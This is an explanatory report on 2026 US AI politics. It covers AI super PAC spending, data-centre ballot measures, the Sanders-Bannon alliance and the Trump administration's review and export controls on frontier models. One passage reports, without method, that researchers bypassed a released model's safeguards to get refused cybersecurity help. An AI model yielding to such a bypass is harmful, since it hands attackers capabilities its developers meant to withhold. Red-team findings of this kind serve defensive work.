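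The group also became more cautious about where it spent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future instead said it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations could be true, but the second cannot explain why donors left.

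### What each side says about the other's donors

Guardrails Alliance criticises Leading the Future for taking its money from the industry that new laws would regulate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers who might support AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future says it supports regulation if the rules are national and have "strong and smart guardrails". Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said he wanted to avoid giving control of the technology to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

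Public First is open to a similar complaint, because its best-known donor, Anthropic, also sells AI. If Sacks is right that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture, its donations could be part of that effort. Carson replies that the movement has wider support, including gifts from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also barred Public First Action from spending its $20 million donation on elections, but the group can use that money for public education and spend more of its other money on campaigns.

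Both sides also have transparency problems. Public First Action's undisclosed donors make its independence hard to judge. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that super PACs in Leading the Future's network had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying.

### Did the money change outcomes?

Both networks could point to respectable win rates. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 congressional races, with two still uncalled, and Public First's won 10 of 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But a group can raise its win rate simply by backing favourites. Suppose that, before anybody spent money, 40 of Leading the Future's candidates had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had a 30% chance. The expected number of victories would be:

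40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 ≈ 41

Those odds are invented, but they show that the group's record is compatible with its money having had no effect at all.

Fairshake's spokesman cited a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the group's $154.5 million went to supporting losing candidates, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

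A low win rate in close races does not prove that the money was useless, because groups may spend most when a friendly candidate is already in trouble. Leading the Future's allies put money into South Carolina in the last weeks because Graham's seat was in danger, and she might have lost by more without the money. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its top five races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

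Campaign money probably has the most effect in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels and may not know the candidates. Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in primaries for seats that Fox News described as reliably Republican. One of the seats was Montana's 1st district, where Flint won the nomination but lost in November. Spending does not guarantee success even in primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries often lost in the Illinois primaries in March.

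Spending money on candidates does not always secure their support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. The group spent another $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no vote or speech to study. Calidas's remark about fear in both parties is some evidence that Fairshake's reputation had an effect before the primaries. By November, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thought members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's money. Researchers could compare how many AI bills similar legislators sponsored before and after the attack on Bores, although the summer's incidents gave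 legislators a separate reason to sponsor bills.

Leading the Future may not need many victories to stop a strict federal law. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass the Senate without 60 votes. But the national framework his group wants would also need 60 votes, and until Congress passes a framework, state AI laws will mostly remain in force.

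## Data centres and the alliance of left and right critics

While super PACs argued over national AI rules in 2026, residents of dozens of American towns voted on data centres. Few people deal with a frontier AI developer, but a proposed data centre can affect their land, water and electricity bills. Local opposition drew in people who had never followed an AI safety bill, and it gave left-wing and right-wing critics of the industry a common cause.

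### What a data centre takes

A data centre houses computers that store and process data, along with equipment to power and cool them. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to the International Energy Agency, cited in AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). The newest are far larger. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reports that Meta designed its Prometheus site in Ohio to grow to one gigawatt, enough for about 800,000 homes. OpenAI and its partners plan a complex elsewhere in the state with a 9.1-gigawatt gas plant, larger than any now operating.

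Many data centres also use water for cooling. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, the council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a single campus. Ohio residents also complained about noise, pollution and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

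### Who pays for the power

A utility may need to build new lines, substations and power stations to serve a data centre. It normally recovers the cost through customers' bills over many years, and state regulators decide how to divide it. If they charge the data centre for everything built for it, households pay nothing extra. If they spread the cost across all customers, households pay part of it, and may keep paying even if the data centre never opens. But where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs.

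The evidence on whether data centres have raised electricity bills is mixed. In November 2025, AP reported that analysts also blamed rising bills on other causes, including grid repairs, protection against wildfires and storms, and higher natural gas prices. In the grid that serves 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, analysts said customers were paying billions of dollars to power data centres, some of them not yet built. Georgia Power, which had raised bills six times in two years, proposed to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mainly for data centres. But the head of the for-profit utilities' trade association said that, outside a few expensive states, electricity rates had largely followed inflation. Data centres have probably raised bills in some regions, but a household cannot tell how much of its increase they caused.

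Congress offered little help. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have asked states to consider acting to stop data centres from raising utility bills. It passed the House in September 2026 but failed in the Senate, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026).

### The ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and took the more restrictive side in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 approved measures that limit or oppose data centres, including five full bans and 12 partial ones. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have allowed or supported data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

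Those figures come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The pollster Alex Lundry, who built a rival tracker, counted 47 measures on the same day and 46 wins for restriction. At least three of his six extra measures were in Maine, where he included more temporary pauses than Ballotpedia did. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that Ballotpedia also counted 47 measures, but from the start of the year to 13 November.

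Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, grouped his 47 measures by type:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure, such as a public vote on large projects | 5 | 51% |
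| Financial conditions for tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Voters seem to have been more certain about specific buildings than about procedures, though different towns voted on each type of measure and only five measures concerned procedure. In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Ohio voters also punished officials, recalling three city commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana.

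These landslides overstate national feeling. Residents' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot (Byrne 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*), so most votes took place where opponents had already organised. National exit polls avoid that problem. NBC News and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, according to Lundry. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

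Other polls found lower opposition. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% opposed a nearby centre and 13% supported one. In POLITICO's October poll, half of Americans opposed one within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. The questions differ too much to compare levels between polls, but opposition rose sharply within POLITICO's own polling.

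The new limits will mostly affect future projects, since state law often protects those that already have approval. Many limits apply only to centres above 25 megawatts, enough for roughly 20,000 homes, or last only 180 days, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026). The article adds that owners of existing centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. It also reports that a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned centres above 25 megawatts statewide, but its backers missed the July deadline for signatures and now aim for 2027. Democratic governors have disagreed about pauses. New York's Kathy Hochul approved a one-year statewide moratorium, while Maine's Janet Mills vetoed one, according to MultiState.

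### Candidates turn against data centres

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026). Among political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned data centres, the share supporting them fell from 42% in January to 3% in October, while the critical share rose from 31% to 57%, according to Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026).

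Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed his position as public opinion changed. In 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She won the election after promising her own moratorium, an end to tax breaks and a requirement that developers cover their full electricity costs.

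Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but that the margin made it hard to say he would have won. Republicans lost heavily across the country, so the Texas result alone is weak evidence about data centres. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used the message mainly in difficult races.

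Even so, Democrats may be gaining ownership of the issue. In an October POLITICO poll, nearly half of Americans said Republicans were the party most eager to build data centres, up from 38% in January, and 44% said Democrats were the party that would stop local development.

### The case for building

Trump's main argument for data centres is that AI will be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that the United States must build the computing power to stay ahead of China. At the local level, supporters argue that data centres bring money. Build American AI, the group linked to Leading the Future, spent at least $2.5 million on television advertisements in Ohio that credited data centres with more than $40 billion of investment and over 95,000 jobs. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce warns that towns that ban data centres will lose investment and tax revenue.

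The tax argument is more persuasive than the jobs argument. In CBS News' polling, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than hurt it. The jobs figure comes from an advertiser, and many of the jobs end when construction does. The Free Press Journal reports that critics also say the centres create too few jobs to justify state incentives.

The administration has tried to address complaints about electricity bills without new rules. In March 2026, Trump announced voluntary agreements under which technology companies would provide their own electricity. In October he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and claimed that unpopular projects had become "extremely popular" after such deals. Some business groups also see some merit in the criticism. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) reports that an official of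 the association opposed blocking investment but said such frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had relied on famous scientists and executives as signatories. For the assembly, it put Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to Trump, on the same stage before nearly 300 people (WKAR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026).

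Sanders worries about jobs, billionaires' power and the loss of human control. *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* (Bowden) reports that in December 2025 he asked how people would get an income if AI did most of the work. At the assembly he promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

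Bannon told the audience that his side were not "doomers" but would not give technology leaders "carte blanche", because the public did not trust those leaders. In RealAmericasVoice (2025), *Bannon on Artificial Intelligence*, he had already complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved more regulation than all of AI. He wants to stop chips, technology and knowledge from passing between the United States and China, and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

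Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended, along with other child-safety campaigners who want tighter controls. Their concern is the danger from products already on sale. Leaders from several religious denominations joined the call for curbs. Religious critics often appeal to human dignity, as Pope Leo XIV has done in warning about AI's effects on justice and work. Organised labour's role in the wider alliance is clearest in Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by unions. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, objects to noise, higher electricity rates and the industry's attempts to choose the public's representatives.

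### Where the allies part

Sanders and Bannon disagree most sharply about China. A treaty to pause AI would require the American and Chinese governments to cooperate and probably to inspect each other's data centres, but Bannon wants to cut contact with China.

Conservative critics of AI disagree about the size of government. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative shares Sanders's fears about job losses, privacy and unaccountable "tech oligarchs", but is reluctant to support new regulation. The writer has fought Sanders over public health insurance and the Green New Deal, so their shared fear of unemployment is unlikely to lead them to agree on a programme for workers.

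The left and right critics also disagree about speech. The same writer fears, like many Republicans who complain of "woke" chatbots, that regulators would build political judgements into AI systems. Bowden reports that progressives want states to be free to restrict AI, including its content. A law to protect children from chatbots could divide the allies, because somebody would have to decide what a chatbot may not tell a child.

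A local ban avoids most of these disputes because its supporters don't have to agree on their reasons. A socialist who distrusts billionaires, a nationalist who distrusts Silicon Valley and a farmer who wants quiet can all vote against the same data centre.

### A vote about AI, or about bills and land?

The remedy depends on why voters object to data centres. If they mainly object to higher bills, companies could win them over by paying for their own power, without making any model safer. Lower bills would not satisfy voters who object to AI itself.

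Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it that people could see and vote against. He cites a survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for. The leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI would benefit if the public's complaint were about bills, but an independent survey in August produced a similar figure for AI. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of people mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs, according to Talking Points Memo. Bills were a less common concern in this survey than in OpenAI's, but in both only about one person in seven named AI itself as the problem.

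Trump's most committed supporters are also more favourable to AI development than to data centres near their homes. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. But 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of home, and only 29% supported one. Distance matters to other voters too. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, people in New Jersey split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found that Democratic advertisements most often linked data centres to living costs or corruption, so campaigns apparently expected voters to have the same priorities.

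There is also evidence that AI itself matters. In the CBS News exit poll, voters with a low opinion of AI were more likely to oppose a local data centre, although opposition to a local project could also lead people to dislike the technology it serves. Steinhauser thinks the buildings stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as for rising energy prices. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) cites a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research, which found that Americans would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than a data centre. Ordinary dislike of living near large facilities cannot easily explain that preference, but fear of higher bills could.

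The present evidence suggests that people oppose data centres mainly because of electricity bills, land and water, and that distrust of AI adds to their opposition. An experiment could test this by describing a building with the same acreage, water use and noise to everyone, while randomly varying whether it trained AI models or stored hospital records, and whether the developer or all customers paid for the new power lines. Suppose 70% opposed an AI centre with shared costs. If opposition fell to 45% when the developer paid, but only to 67% when the building stored hospital records, bills would matter far more than AI. The opposite result would mean that voters were mainly judging AI when asked about a local building.

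## How the US president has governed AI without legislation

In 2026, Trump administration officials decided when customers could use three of the most capable AI models, although Congress had passed no law setting up a system for such decisions. Trump had begun his term by revoking Biden's safety rules. Less than seventeen months later, his Commerce Department forced an American company to withdraw two products.

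### What a president can do alone

A president cannot create new legal duties for private companies by decree. Federal agencies may use only the powers that Congress has given them, so a compulsory licence for new AI models would need a statute. But many older statutes are broad, and the government is a large customer.

| Tool | Hold on a company | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to federal agencies | None directly, but agencies may then use existing laws against it | The president or a successor, by signing another order |
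| Procurement | A supplier that refuses the terms loses sales, and other contractors may have to drop it | The department that set the terms, or a court |
| Export control | It needs a licence to serve foreigners, and violations can bring fines or prison | The Commerce Department, by letter |
| Negotiated promise | No penalty except bad publicity and the risk of stricter measures | The company, by breaking it |

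The tools work better together because a company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise to an official who can also cancel its contracts. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* makes this point about the government as a customer. Just Security adds that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest.

In 2025 Trump mostly used these powers to remove constraints on developers. His AI Action Plan, published that July, called for removing "onerous" regulations, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He signed the order against state AI laws in December. His order on "woke AI" was an early exception, because it used federal purchasing to influence how models answer questions.

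### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first major confrontation was over the terms of Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

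The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations, which elected governments normally decide. But suppliers can normally choose what they sell, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the administration moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hegseth went further than ending the contract and also stopped other companies from using Claude in their defence work.

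Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California threw out the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

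The second statute covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, with Trump choosing the two in the majority and George H. W. Bush the dissenter.

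Because the government needed to win only one of the two cases, Anthropic remained excluded from defence work, though civilian agencies may still use Claude. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could affect Anthropic's competitors too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law associated with hostile suppliers could now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

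In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

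### The order Trump postponed and then signed

In April, during this dispute, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. By early May, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

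Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that David Sacks telephoned the president that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that a "voluntary" review could become a licence in practice. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

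On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. The main change Lennett found was a shorter review period, 30 days instead of 90. The order, Executive Order 14409, is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the review works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in electronic spying, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
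2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The partners' turn comes after the 30 days, so the public may wait longer than a month. Trump included a clause stating that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, whereas Biden's reporting rules covered biological weapons and models that evade human control.

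Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, though he said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Bernie Sanders thought a voluntary scheme did almost nothing to protect Americans. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more hopeful, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities was a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order because a future mandatory system would need one.

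Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

### Ninety minutes to comply

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and got Fable to do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse.

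On 12 June the department told Anthropic in writing that it needed a licence to offer either model to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

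Anthropic replied that other available models could do what the researchers had shown. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, thought the information Fable had revealed was much more useful to defenders than attackers (Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*). But Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the government had some reason to worry about a public version whose safeguards people could bypass. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the administration disclosed no specific threat.

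The Atlantic Council thought export controls were the wrong tool. Such controls usually restrict defined uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off an entire service for a whole class of people. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the department sent its instructions in unpublished letters and put nothing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

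The department restored access for certain trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would remain limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic therefore accepted continuing duties that no statute or published rule imposed on its competitors.

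### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the analysis firm Stratfor. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

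The law did not require OpenAI to wait, but the government had shut down a competitor's newest models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, as quoted by PYMNTS. He thought officials had not hired the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks for so long.

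### The framework that stayed secret

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the administration briefed leading companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and told them it would not publish the text.

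People briefed at the meetings told Axios that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art". Excluding open models spares their developers a delay but leaves a gap, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. This makes it hard for a start-up to plan a launch date. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings may also decline to take part because they know too little about the framework (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). In September a coalition of left and right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI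 review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

On 30 October the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The only one about the government's legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing.

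The government's letter cited confidential business information and the risk of "grave damage to national security". These are plausible reasons to hide the list of partners, which could show hackers whom to attack to steal an unreleased model, but weaker reasons to hide the entire framework. Officials could keep the NSA's benchmark secret but publish the deadlines, the grounds for a restriction and a company's options if it disagrees.

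### A "morally binding" accord

By late September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace had increased the pressure on Trump to act. On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", he met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI at the White House. They signed a one-page accord that promised "four layers of controls and audits" to make sure models behave as intended. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the layers include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The companies also promised to prevent their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, and to meet regularly to agree on standards.

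Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vance presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from fifteen companies in 2023. Its most demanding promise is outside audits, a duty similar to one that California's legislators had dropped when they wrote SB 53. But an audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the result, and the one-page accord leaves most of that to the companies. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely told the public it had completed audits might face a legal penalty, though one that openly abandoned the promise probably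 would not.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence two months earlier, chairs it. He previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

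The members include Vance, Hegseth and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are external participants (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). One of these men declared Anthropic a security risk, and another persuaded Trump to postpone the first order.

According to press reports, the charter requires the task force to study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. The task force must also consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Its most concrete task is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. It can recommend such a duty,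 but a general requirement would probably need an act of Congress.

The group has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a few weeks after the new Democratic Congress meets. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the group was no substitute for a lasting strategy with congressional approval. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve, but Congress gave both of those bodies enforcement powers.

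### The case for acting without Congress

The administration can claim speed as its main advantage. The Commerce Department suspended Fable within days of its release, while Congress passed none of the frontier AI bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Executive action is also flexible. The NSA can change its benchmark when models improve, whereas legislators must amend the law to change a statutory threshold such as 10^26 operations.

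Case-by-case review may also reduce one form of regulatory capture. A company cannot easily lobby for rules that burden start-ups when the review is voluntary and covers only the most capable models. The White House fact sheet says the administration does not pick "winners and losers". But this defence is less convincing than the argument from speed, because three of the largest developers saw the framework in draft while smaller ones could not read even the final version.

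Officials also cite competition with China. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). On this view, a short review of a few models protects the country with less risk of falling behind than a permanent regulator would. In August, five Democratic senators used the same concern to ask for a statute, arguing that sudden, unexplained restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

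### Licensing without published rules

Critics on the left and right have described the result as a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, told Semafor that the Trump team was preparing something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the voluntary order had really set up a mandatory preapproval system.

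Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that Trump's programme amounted to licensing. He accepted that no single step was a licence, but argued that together the steps amounted to one, because officials set the standard, chose or approved the first users and decided when a wider release could begin. Companies that might resist had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner noted that Biden's order had placed only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, both small compared with Trump's programme.

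In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

There is strong evidence that companies felt obliged to comply in June, but the evidence since then is weaker. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive", which may mean the company had come to value it. The best test would be a company that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. But neither the administration nor the companies have to say who took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out, so a refusal could go unnoticed.

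Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagined officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart, or delaying a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. He did not claim that either had happened.

Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department restricted its models. However, the California court's finding of retaliation concerned only the Pentagon, and the administration also delayed OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The record therefore does not show that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic, but because the standard is unpublished, the company cannot show that it was treated differently.

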